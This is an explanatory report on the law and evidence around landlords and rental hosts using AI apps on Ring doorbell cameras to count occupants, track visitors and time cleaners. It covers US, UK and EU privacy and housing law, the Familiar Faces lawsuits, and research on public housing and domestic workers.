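Strict occupancy limits put families with children at particular risk. Guidance from the US housing department, known as the Keating memorandum, treats two people per bedroom as generally reasonable but also considers the size of the rooms, the layout of the home and the ages of the children. A head count leaves out these other factors. If a couple in a large one-bedroom flat has a baby, the app would count three people, but a landlord who treated the baby as an unauthorised occupant might break the law.

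A neutral policy can also be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without a good enough reason, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). An app that wrongly reported more breaches for one racial group could lead to such a claim, but the tenant would have to connect the difference to the landlord's policy, which would be hard without data from other homes. A presidential order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give these cases low priority, so tenants may have to bring them privately.

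Disability law matters for alerts about pets because landlords generally have to make reasonable exceptions to their rules for tenants with disabilities, including for assistance animals.

The Fair Housing Act applies less clearly to a weekend at a holiday rental, because courts distinguish homes from places where people stay only briefly. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in hotels and similar lodging. It does not prohibit discrimination against families with children, so a host may have more freedom to limit children than a landlord does.

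### What the rental platforms require

Guests get most of their protection from the platforms they book through. Airbnb's *Restrictions on security cameras and other devices in homes* bans indoor cameras, even if they are switched off, with a narrow exception for certain licensed properties in Japan. Hosts must disclose in the listing the location of each doorbell camera or other outdoor camera, including any they control in the hallway of an apartment building.

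Vrbo, another holiday rental platform, also bans cameras that capture the inside of a property. A Vrbo spokesperson told AARP that the ban applies to such cameras even if they are mounted outside, so a doorbell camera pointed through a glass door could break the rule. Hosts must disclose outdoor cameras and give extra information about any that capture a pool.

Furnished Finder, a site for furnished rentals that typically last a month or more, has stricter rules. Its *Surveillance & Recording Device Policy* bars both landlords and guests from putting a recording device inside the rented property, even if the other side agrees. Exterior doorbells must have a legitimate purpose, such as security or "access monitoring". The listing must disclose the type of device, its general location and the areas it covers.

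Airbnb and Furnished Finder have different rules for the indoor sensors that work alongside some Ring apps. Airbnb allows noise monitors that do not record audio if the host discloses them and keeps them out of bedrooms, bathrooms and sleeping areas. Furnished Finder defines a surveillance device as anything that can capture audio, video or "motion data". Minut's sensor measures motion, so on an ordinary reading of these rules, a landlord could use it in an Airbnb living room but not inside a Furnished Finder rental.

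These rules are conditions for using a platform. The platform may remove a listing if a guest reports a hidden camera, but its rules don't apply to a stay booked directly with the host. State law applies to both kinds of booking.

### Does disclosing a camera also disclose the AI?

Guests usually do not learn from a camera disclosure that software analyses the video. Airbnb asks hosts to describe each device, its location and whether it will be on. One of its sample disclosures mentions a doorbell camera that monitors the front door and the hallway of an apartment building. A host could publish that disclosure and then use Lumeo to search the hallway video for every appearance of one guest.

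Furnished Finder requires landlords to disclose the areas a device monitors, which gives guests more detail, but it does not require them to name an app or explain what it does. A guest who sees "Ring doorbell, front entrance" might expect the host to check the video after a burglary, but would have less reason to expect an app to count their friends automatically or a second company to keep the pictures.

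Hosts could fix this by adding a sentence such as "Software from another company counts people at the front door and alerts us if there are more than six." A host who deliberately conceals the software might face a complaint under a state consumer protection law, but it is unclear whether a court would consider the omission important enough to violate the law. Illinois's biometric law is much clearer, because a general notice about a camera does not meet its requirements.

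### Employees and self-employed cleaners

Some states require employers to tell employees about electronic monitoring, but these laws differ in what they cover. New York requires employers to give written notice if they monitor employees' phone calls, emails or internet use. Employees must acknowledge the notice, but the law does not give them a right to object. The law probably does not cover a doorbell that records when a cleaner arrives, because the doorbell does not monitor any of these.

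Connecticut's law is more relevant because it explicitly covers cameras. Employers must give prior written notice of the types of monitoring they may use on their premises, with exceptions including some security monitoring in areas open to the public. A property company that times its own cleaners in Connecticut with a doorbell app would have good reason to give notice.

Such laws usually don't cover self-employed cleaners. Connecticut's definition of an employee depends on whether the employer controls how the person does the work, as well as the result. A cleaner who chooses their own hours, brings their own equipment and works for ten hosts is unlikely to qualify. But a host cannot avoid employment law just by calling someone self-employed, and a cleaner who works full-time under one company's instructions may legally be an employee.

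The same uncertainty affects the clause on workplace notice and consent in Amazon's policy for Ring apps. The clause does not create a new right to consent, so if state law doesn't require a self-employed cleaner to be notified or to consent, the clause probably doesn't either.

Workers can still sue over an invasion of privacy, but cases about limited monitoring are difficult to win. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), an employer hid a camera in an office shared by two employees to find out who was using a computer at night. The California Supreme Court agreed that the camera intruded on their privacy but ruled for the employer, partly because the monitoring was narrow and the camera never recorded them. A cleaner would have an even weaker case against the use of a visible doorbell that logs when they arrive.

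Self-employed cleaners may have more protection in California if they work for a large company. The state's privacy law covers information about contractors as well as employees. From January 2027, its regulations also require covered businesses to give notice before they use software to make certain important decisions with little human involvement, including those about contractors' pay. This requirement would probably not apply to a host who reads the doorbell record and then questions a cleaner's invoice.

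### Illinois requires consent for faces but probably not for head counts

Illinois has the best-known biometric privacy law in the US, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Before scanning someone's face geometry, a private business or individual must tell the person in writing, explain the purpose and how long the scan will be kept, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

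An employer can make the release a condition of the job, so a cleaner whose face an app scans to record their hours may have little choice about consenting. But visitors have no contract with the landlord, and the landlord or the developer would need a release from each of them before the scan.

BIPA can apply to products people use at home. *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025), a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, discusses a federal judge's decision to let 1.2 million Alexa users in Illinois sue Amazon as a group. The users allege that Alexa's Voice ID feature violated BIPA. The decision did not establish that Amazon was liable.

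Counting people without recognising them probably falls outside BIPA, because a person detector can find the general shape of a body without measuring the face. The law also excludes ordinary photographs from its definition of a biometric identifier. A landlord who recognises a tenant's sister in a doorbell picture has not scanned her face geometry.

Apps that use faces to avoid counting someone twice are harder to classify. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that BIPA did not cover the "face signatures" Facebook had created from photos of people who did not use the site, because Meta could not use them to identify those people. A developer could make the same argument about a temporary number used to tell guests apart during an evening. The argument would be weaker if the app kept the face data and recognised the same guest on the next visit.

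Other laws are narrower or harder for individuals to enforce. Texas requires notice and consent before someone captures a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can sue. Portland, Oregon, restricts private use of facial recognition in places open to the public. Most states have no similar law that lets a visitor sue a landlord over a face scan.

### The lawsuits over Ring's Familiar Faces

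A lawsuit over Ring's Familiar Faces feature will test whether other laws can fill this gap. The feature names people in alerts once the account owner has labelled them. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*, Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Washington state. He alleges that the feature scanned his face at the homes of friends and family without his consent.

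Sigwalt proposed a nationwide class of people whose face data the feature had collected or used, with a separate group for Virginia residents. He claims intrusion upon seclusion, negligence, unjust enrichment and violations of three Virginia laws, which cover consumer protection, computer crime and the use of someone's likeness. He did not sue under BIPA, and Ring does not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland.

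The central argument is that Ring's facial recognition feature has to scan everyone's face to check whether it matches someone the owner knows, but only the owner agrees to this. Markey (2026), a US senator who has pressed Amazon about the feature, wrote that people in front of the camera have no comparable way to consent.

Amazon (2025) told Markey in an earlier letter that Familiar Faces was "responsible innovation" and that facial recognition was common in smart cameras. Ring encrypts the data and keeps the feature off until an owner enables it. But Ring (2025) told EFF that it processes the face data in the cloud rather than on the device, so the data does leave the home.

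Ring deletes an unnamed profile after 30 days without a match and any profile after 180 days without one. These limits help someone who visits once, but a tenant who walks past the doorbell every day would never go 180 days without a match, so a landlord could keep the tenant's profile for the whole lease.

In September, Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case. *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026) reports two of its arguments: that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that they cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise.

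The first argument raises a practical problem for people who appear on someone else's camera, because they cannot see whether the owner has turned on facial recognition and may need the company's records to find out. Amazon's second argument could be harder to overcome. Virginia has a general privacy law with rules on biometric data, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, which suggests that lawmakers did not want individuals to sue over these practices.

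The plaintiffs have filed an amended complaint, according to their law firm, Hagens Berman, which now lists the case as *Ortega v. Amazon*. As of early November, no court had certified a class or found Amazon liable, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Your Face on File* (2026). Google is defending similar cases over its Nest cameras, and a judge in California combined those cases in September.

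A win for the plaintiffs would not automatically make landlords liable, because the defendants are Amazon and Ring. But landlords should not assume the companies will obtain consent for them. According to SmarterArticles, Ring recommends that owners notify anyone they save as a Familiar Face and warns that some laws require visitors' explicit consent before an owner turns the feature on.

### Landlords have more duties in the UK and the EU

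A British landlord who records identifiable people at a rental generally has to comply with the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR). The law exempts purely personal or household activities, but letting a property is a business. The Ring Appstore is not available in Britain, but the same law applies to Ring's own AI features and to rental software from elsewhere.

The landlord needs a lawful basis for the recording, and consent is only one of the options. Tenants may feel unable to refuse someone who controls their home, so their consent may not be valid. The landlord would more likely rely on "legitimate interests", which means identifying a genuine purpose, showing that the recording is necessary for it, and checking that the effect on people's privacy does not outweigh it. For example, preventing burglary is a stronger reason to use a doorbell camera than tracking how often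 a tenant's partner stays.

People also have a right to know who is recording them and why. In its guidance on video surveillance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, advises organisations to use clear signs, keep recordings no longer than necessary and assess the risks before they start. It is particularly cautious about recording conversations. If an app checks whether tenants comply with their lease, a sign that mentions only "CCTV for security" would not explain this properly.

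Self-employed cleaners have more protection in the UK than under most US workplace laws. The ICO's guidance on monitoring workers covers contractors and people who find work through apps as well as employees. A host who uses a doorbell camera to time cleaners should therefore tell them and be able to explain why a less intrusive method, such as asking for a photo of the finished room, would not work.

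In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a county court judge in Oxford applied these principles to Ring devices. Mary Fairhurst objected to several cameras that her neighbour, Jon Woodard, said he used to prevent crime. The judge found that Woodard had harassed Fairhurst and broken data protection law. The judge particularly criticised a camera covering the parking area and the devices' ability to record conversations well beyond the area they filmed.

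The judge was more accepting of video from Woodard's doorbell, because it captured Fairhurst only briefly as she walked past and he had a legitimate interest in protecting his home. A landlord might cite that part of the decision, but a tenant regularly uses their own front door rather than just walking past it. The decision also does not bind other courts, and much of it depended on how Woodard behaved towards his neighbour.

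UK and EU law require extra justification for facial recognition. If a landlord uses face data to identify someone, explicit consent is often the only realistic basis. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, these stricter rules apply when a business stores face data to recognise a returning visitor, even if it never learns their name. A face-based guest counter that might avoid BIPA under *Zellmer* could therefore need explicit consent in France. A simple head count would not, although the video would still contain personal data.

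### A worked case: one doorbell, one tenant and a month of visitors

Suppose a landlord owns the Ring doorbell at the only entrance to a rented house. The lease names one tenant and mentions a "security camera" but no app. For 30 days, an app records everyone who arrives or leaves. It does not recognise faces, but the landlord sees from the pictures that the tenant's partner stayed on 11 nights. The landlord then sends a warning about an unauthorised occupant.

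A US court would probably first consider what the lease allows. Staying eleven nights in a month may be a breach if the lease limits overnight visitors to ten nights, but it does not show that the partner has moved in. Even if the partner has moved in, that might not matter in New York, where state law generally lets a sole tenant share the home with one additional occupant and that person's dependent children.

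In a privacy claim, the court would consider where the camera pointed, what the landlord had disclosed and how the landlord used the record. The landlord would have a stronger case if the camera was visible and filmed only the front step. The tenant could argue that agreeing to a security camera did not mean agreeing to a log of overnight visitors. The month of recording is shorter than either period in *Mora*, and a US court could reasonably decide the case either way. Repeated messages about the partner would strengthen a claim that the landlord had interfered with the tenant's quiet enjoyment.

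If the doorbell had also recorded the couple talking on the step, the court would have to decide whether the conversation was private and who had consented to the recording. The tenant might have a stronger claim over ten minutes of audio than over the month of silent video.

New York City's tenant data law would not apply, because the property is a single house and the doorbell does not unlock the door. Workplace notice laws would not cover the tenant's paid carer either, since the landlord is not the carer's employer. If the tenant had booked the house through Furnished Finder, the landlord should have disclosed the doorbell and the area it covered, but the platform's policy does not mention the app.

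A fair housing investigator would compare this warning with the landlord's treatment of other tenants. If the landlord had ignored similar stays at two other houses, the investigator would look for a reason, such as the partner's race. Some small landlords who rent out a single-family house without an agent are exempt from parts of the Fair Housing Act, but the Civil Rights Act of 1866 still prohibits them from discriminating by race when they rent out property.

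Biometric law would become relevant if the landlord tagged the partner's face so that an app could report the next visit. Illinois law would require a written release from the partner, and the tenant could not sign it for them.

In Britain, the ICO would expect the landlord to explain why a month of records was necessary to enforce the lease. That would be difficult, because the landlord could first have asked the tenant who else was living there. EU regulators expect a stronger justification for keeping security video longer than about 72 hours, and this log covers ten times that. The partner could also ask the landlord for a copy of their personal data, including the doorbell pictures, and would normally be entitled to a reply within a month.

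## What good and what harm has camera monitoring of renters done?

No publicly reported case appears to link an app from the Ring Appstore to an eviction, a penalty for a guest or a worker's firing. The lawsuit over Familiar Faces that Hale reported in June 2026 concerns Ring's own facial recognition. Evidence of benefits and harms therefore comes from older or similar systems: ordinary cameras at short-term rentals, security cameras in public housing, and indoor cameras in homes where nannies and other domestic workers work.

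The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the apps are harmless. The store has been open for less than a year, and tenants or guests may never learn that an app influenced a landlord's decision. In much of the US, a private landlord can decline to renew a lease without giving a reason, and a host can write a bad review without mentioning a camera.

### What hosts gain from a camera at the door

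A host who posts on Airbnb's community forum as Michelle53 described installing a Ring doorbell at a rental that she limits to four people because of the fire code. At the first booking afterwards, five people walked in at 4:30 a.m. Before she had the doorbell, she had to use the beds, dishes and towels that had been used to work out whether extra guests had stayed.

The host felt "a bit weird" about watching the guests arrive but was glad to have evidence, and she planned to charge for the fifth person. She also worried that a neighbour's complaint about overcrowding could get her listing removed. She could see all five guests in the video, so she didn't need an app to count them.

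Other hosts have similar reasons for monitoring guests. For *Well-intended but half-hearted* (2024), Park, He and colleagues interviewed 15 hosts who used smart devices at their rentals or were interested in doing so. One said that groups sometimes brought ten more people than agreed. Another had cameras because guests kept organising parties, which her condominium banned. A third checked the camera to see when guests had left so she could start cleaning.

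Parties are rare, however. Airbnb has said that well under 0.1% of reservations in 2023 led to a report of a party, and that the rate had fallen by about half since it banned parties in 2020. Even at 0.1%, a host with 50 bookings a year would expect one reported party every 20 years. The risk is higher for a large house in a popular party town, and a single party can cause expensive damage. Airbnb's figure leaves out unreported parties and guests who quietly bring one extra person.

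A doorbell is less useful for finding out who caused damage. One host surveyed for *Smart Devices in Airbnbs* (Mare, Roesner and Kohno, 2020) had cameras at the front and back doors but said it would be difficult to check for damage without invading guests' privacy. Another host did catch a guest breaking a no-pets rule, because a front-door camera recorded the guest bringing in a dog.

There is less evidence about checking on cleaners, and arrival and departure times do not show whether anyone cleaned the bathroom.

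### Would a sensor without a camera be enough?

A noise sensor may work better than a doorbell camera for detecting parties because it measures the noise neighbours complain about. Indoor sensors such as Minut's are also meant to detect smoking and crowding. The table compares a doorbell camera with other ways to answer a landlord's questions.

| What the landlord wants to know | Option without a camera | What a doorbell camera adds |
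|---|---|---|
| Is there a party? | Noise sensor | A view of people arriving, perhaps before the noise starts |
| Are too many people inside? | Occupancy sensor | Pictures in which the landlord can count people |
| Is someone smoking indoors? | Smoke sensor | Almost nothing |
| Did a guest bring a pet? | Inspection after the stay | A picture of the animal, if it used that door |
| Who caused the damage? | Photos of the rooms before and after each stay | A record of who came in, but not of who broke what |
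| Did the cleaner do the work? | Photos of the finished rooms | Arrival and departure times |

A host with a strict fire limit on occupancy has the best case for a camera. Some occupancy sensors estimate the number of people by counting nearby phones, so they can miss a child without a phone or count a guest with two phones twice. A picture showing five faces is much better evidence of how many people are there. A host who mainly wants to prevent late-night noise has less need for pictures.

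Guests don't necessarily prefer sensors to cameras. In the survey by Mare and colleagues, motion sensors were among the three devices guests least wanted in a rental, along with cameras and voice assistants. One guest with three children worried that a host would judge the family for being louder than average. An indoor sensor also monitors guests for the whole stay, while a doorbell camera records them only when they pass the door.

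Some hosts avoid problems with extra guests without using any device. In the forum discussion that Michelle53 started, another host said he charged the same price whether one person or eight stayed, so he never had to chase anyone for money. A flat price doesn't enforce a fire-safety limit on occupancy, but it removes one reason for guests to hide how many people are coming. Others suggested stating the limit in the first message to a guest or charging a very high fee for each extra person.

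It is unclear whether doorbell cameras or indoor sensors prevent more parties or complaints. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar properties that used doorbell cameras, indoor sensors or neither.

### How public housing agencies used cameras against tenants

The best-documented harm is in US public housing, which local agencies run for people on low incomes. In *Eyes on the poor*, a Washington Post investigation, MacMillan (2023) reported that agencies bought cameras to fight crime and then used the footage to punish or evict tenants, sometimes for minor breaches. The investigation drew on court records, interviews with tenants and lawyers, and responses from more than 60 agencies in 27 states.

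In Steubenville, Ohio, the housing agency used footage in court to help evict a man who had spat in a hallway and a woman who had taken a cart from a shared laundry room. It also threatened to evict Melanie Otis, who has impaired vision, after cameras recorded her lending her key fob to a visitor. The agency let her stay when she explained that the visitor was a friend bringing her groceries. Its director said the agency had other concerns about all three tenants.

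The closest example of what a landlord could do with a Ring app comes from New Bedford, Massachusetts. The housing agency there limited overnight visitors to 21 nights a year and suspected that a tenant, Tania Acabou, had her ex-husband living with her. Staff placed a digital marker beside her front door in their video software, which then flagged every movement near the marker. When the property manager suspected that the ex-husband was leaving through the back door, she pointed a portable camera at it too.

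Acabou relied on her ex-husband to look after their two children while she drove a bus during the day and studied at night. She said she had given the agency evidence that he lived elsewhere. The agency's security director said it had tried to reach an agreement, but she would not admit that he lived with her. The software could find his visits in hours of video, but the two sides still disagreed about where he lived. She eventually agreed to leave to keep a formal eviction off her record, and her new home is smaller and more expensive.

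An agency may not need to show a tenant the footage. Gavin Bates, a lawyer who represents tenants in New Bedford, said that video often shows a breach, but that some tenants without lawyers make bad decisions because they believe the agency when it says it has footage. Introducing a television interview with MacMillan, *How surveillance cameras are being used to punish public housing residents*, Desjardins and Corkery said that some punishments were based on incorrect assumptions.

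There are no national figures on how often cameras lead to evictions. In the 10 states and 34 cities that Princeton University's Eviction Lab tracks, public housing agencies carried out at least 5,576 evictions in 2022, about twice as many as in 2021. A pandemic ban on evictions ended in 2021, so the increase does not show that cameras led to more evictions.

The cameras may also have helped prevent or solve serious crimes. Officials in Richmond, Virginia, told the Post that new cameras had helped solve 10 of the previous year's 14 homicides in public housing. Some tenants were happy to have more cameras outside their doors, while others said the cameras didn't work. Few of the agencies could provide data showing that cameras had made their buildings safer.

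A private landlord with one doorbell camera has far less equipment than these public housing agencies. Steubenville's agency had 161 cameras and a former police detective in charge of security. But public housing agencies generally need a good reason to evict someone, which gives tenants a chance to challenge the footage, while a private landlord who doesn't renew a lease may never have to show the footage to anyone.

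### What has changed since the investigation

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which funds public housing, acted after Post reporters shared their findings but before the paper published them. In April 2023, it banned future recipients of its safety grants from spending the money on facial recognition or "automated surveillance", a term it did not define. Agencies could keep using systems they had already bought. HUD also said that using grant-funded cameras to punish lease violations did not break the grants' terms, although it had never intended the cameras for that purpose.

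Later that May, House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2023) cited the investigation when they wrote to HUD asking it to protect tenants from "discriminatory surveillance systems". A white paper from the University of Michigan (2024) found that cameras, facial recognition and AI had become more common in public housing and were increasingly contributing to evictions for minor breaches. It also found that the technology had a poor record of identifying residents accurately. Advocates and legislators disagree about whether to ban it in public housing or regulate it more strictly.

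*Rental Housing* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined several technologies that landlords use, including facial recognition. It recommended that HUD give public housing agencies clearer written directions on facial recognition. Those directions would not apply to a private landlord who uses a doorbell app to count visitors.

### What guests are willing to share

Most guests in the survey by Mare and colleagues did not mind a host knowing how many people were staying. The researchers surveyed 554 guests and 82 hosts, more than 90% of them in the US, through a website for paid online tasks in 2018 and 2019. About half of the hosts wanted to know the number of guests, and 23% of guests did not want to share it. More guests, about half, did not want to share information about their visitors, which a third of hosts wanted.

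A guest who objects to being counted may struggle to avoid it. The researchers calculated that if guests chose hosts at random, about half of their stays would be with a host who wanted to know the number of guests. Hosts probably count guests less often than that, because some who want the number may not collect it.

In their written answers, 168 guests raised the possibility of a host spying on them through smart devices, and 73 were concerned that a host might treat them unfairly because of what a device revealed. Guests said they would find it "creepy" if a host used data from a device to confront them about a broken rule, even if they knew the device was there.

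Hosts seem to think about privacy mainly in terms of cameras. About half of the hosts Park and colleagues interviewed thought it necessary to disclose cameras, but hosts were unsure about other devices or thought guests did not need to know about them. Hosts with this attitude might not think to disclose an app either. In an earlier study, *Exploring Smart Home Device Use by Airbnb Hosts* (2020), ten hosts were more concerned about protecting their properties from misuse than about guests' privacy.

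### What domestic workers say about cameras

Interviews with domestic workers give a better idea of what it is like to work under a camera someone else controls. *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues, 2022) draws on 2019 interviews with 25 nannies, au pairs and babysitters in the US, 22 of whom had worked around indoor cameras. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK and focuses on cameras and speakers with AI features.

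Most of the American workers believed they had a right to know about a camera, and some said they might quit if they found a hidden one. Their views also depended on the camera's purpose. Several accepted parents using a camera to check on a child but objected to parents using it to criticise their work. Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues compared the views of 25 nannies and 16 parents, apparently as part of the same research project. They found that nannies were mostly comfortable with smart speakers and televisions because these had nothing to do with them. Indoor cameras, however, were often there to monitor the nannies.

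Workers who knew about a camera still had little control over it. Very few of the nannies thought they could set conditions on its use, and none had helped choose its settings. Some feared that asking questions would make them look as if they had something to hide. In the UK study, some migrant workers felt unable to refuse a job with intrusive cameras because they might lose their income or visa. Workers also said that contracts might mention "CCTV" without explaining that it included AI features.

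Many workers changed how they behaved. One American nanny felt she was "putting on a show", and a British worker said people start to act for the camera. Some of the British workers also feared that employers would judge their performance by how quickly they responded to an AI alert about a crying baby. A cleaner might have the same concern about an app that records arrival times, especially if the host never discusses what counts as late.

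A few workers described more serious consequences. One nanny told Bernd and colleagues that her employers had cited camera footage as their official reason for firing her, though she believed the real reason was personal. She said she was then refused unemployment benefits. Another had quit because her employers constantly checked the cameras and messaged her about what she was doing wrong.

Cameras can also protect workers. One nanny preferred working with them because they could prove she had not caused a child's injury. Some of the British workers said footage could settle disputes or show that they were doing a good job. This benefit depends on the employer keeping the video and being willing to share it.

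These interviews show what kinds of problems can arise but not how common they are. They probably overstate a doorbell camera's effect on a cleaner, who may pass it only twice in a visit, while a nanny can be on an indoor camera all day. A tenant lives with the doorbell and passes it more often than a cleaner does, but none of these studies interviewed tenants about a landlord's camera.

### What campaigners and landlords want

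Tenants' groups see cameras as part of landlords' wider power over them. The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, which researches evictions and housing technology, argues that facial recognition and security cameras create and worsen problems in New York City housing. It also discusses regulation and gives tenants advice on investigating their landlords' technology. Kairos, a US campaign group, says in its guide that corporate landlords watch tenants to find "excuses to evict and harass". Acabou's experience fits part of this criticism, but New Bedford's security director said the agency tried to avoid evictions.

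Tenants have sometimes stopped landlords from installing monitoring systems. In 2019, the owner of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn dropped a plan for facial recognition at the entrances after more than 100 tenants formally objected. They knew about the plan because the owner needed approval from the state's housing agency. A landlord who adds an app to an existing doorbell doesn't usually need such approval, so tenants may not get the same chance to object.

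EFF has continued to criticise Ring, though not specifically over landlords. *Amazon Ring's New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy* (Guariglia and Budington, 2026) advised customers in November to think twice before buying a flying camera for their homes. EFF's wider objection to Ring storing footage centrally would apply to a rental even if the landlord never installed an app.

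A policy analyst at the Public Housing Authorities Directors Association, which represents people who run public housing, told MacMillan that federal funding cuts had forced some agencies to stop helping tenants with addiction and mental health problems. An earlier federal programme provided more than $100 million a year for social services and security, while the newer safety grants provided $10 million a year, mainly for equipment. On this account, some agencies relied on cameras partly because they could no longer afford other ways to deal with crime.

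A landlord can also keep a camera for security and promise not to use it for anything else. In Charlottesville, Virginia, housing officials met with tenants before installing a new camera system and learned that the tenants did not want staff using it to watch for lease violations. The officials pledged not to do so. A private landlord could put a similar promise in the lease.

### Does an app change the scale of monitoring?

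The simplest defence of the apps is that landlords could already watch the same recordings without them. According to Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now*, Ring keeps a subscriber's videos for 180 days unless the subscriber chooses a shorter period. A landlord could therefore look back over six months of video, without an app, to see how often a tenant's partner visits.

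Few landlords would have time to watch every recording. A doorbell that detects motion 40 times a day would make 7,200 recordings in 180 days. At 30 seconds each, they would take 60 hours to watch, or 600 hours for a landlord with ten such houses. The hosts in the study by Park and colleagues mostly used cameras to check arrivals and departures, and looked during a stay if they thought something was wrong. An app can analyse every recording it receives, even if nobody has complained.

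Automation could let landlords enforce rules they previously had little way of checking. To show that a visitor had stayed more than 21 nights in a year, a landlord might need records from many months. Ring stores video for only about half a year by default, but an app could keep a log for the whole year and add up the nights.

An app can also change who comes under suspicion. New Bedford's security director said his team usually investigated 10 to 15 people at a time, and Acabou's case began when the agency already suspected her of breaking a rule. An app could check every household. If it covered 200 households that followed the rules and wrongly flagged 2% of them each month, about four a month might have to explain themselves to a landlord who would otherwise probably never have looked at them.

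The app's log may also outlast the video. If Ring deletes a recording after 180 days but the app keeps the entry "five people, 11:40 p.m.", the tenant has no video to challenge it with. He and colleagues heard from a worker who found a previous worker's name still stored in an employer's smart speaker and worried that her own data would remain there after she left.

Landlords can monitor people closely without a third-party app. The head of security in Steubenville routinely used his cameras to investigate unauthorised guests, and Ring's own AI video search could save a landlord much of the work of reviewing recordings. An app makes the biggest difference for a landlord who has many properties and little time, or who would not otherwise have thought to check the recordings.

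Automation could even reduce monitoring if automated alerts replaced the video. Mare and colleagues suggested a camera that alerts the host when a guest brings a pet but does not let the host watch the video during the stay, so the host wouldn't see who else the guest brings home. The Ring apps for rentals don't work this way, because the account owner can still watch everything the doorbell records.
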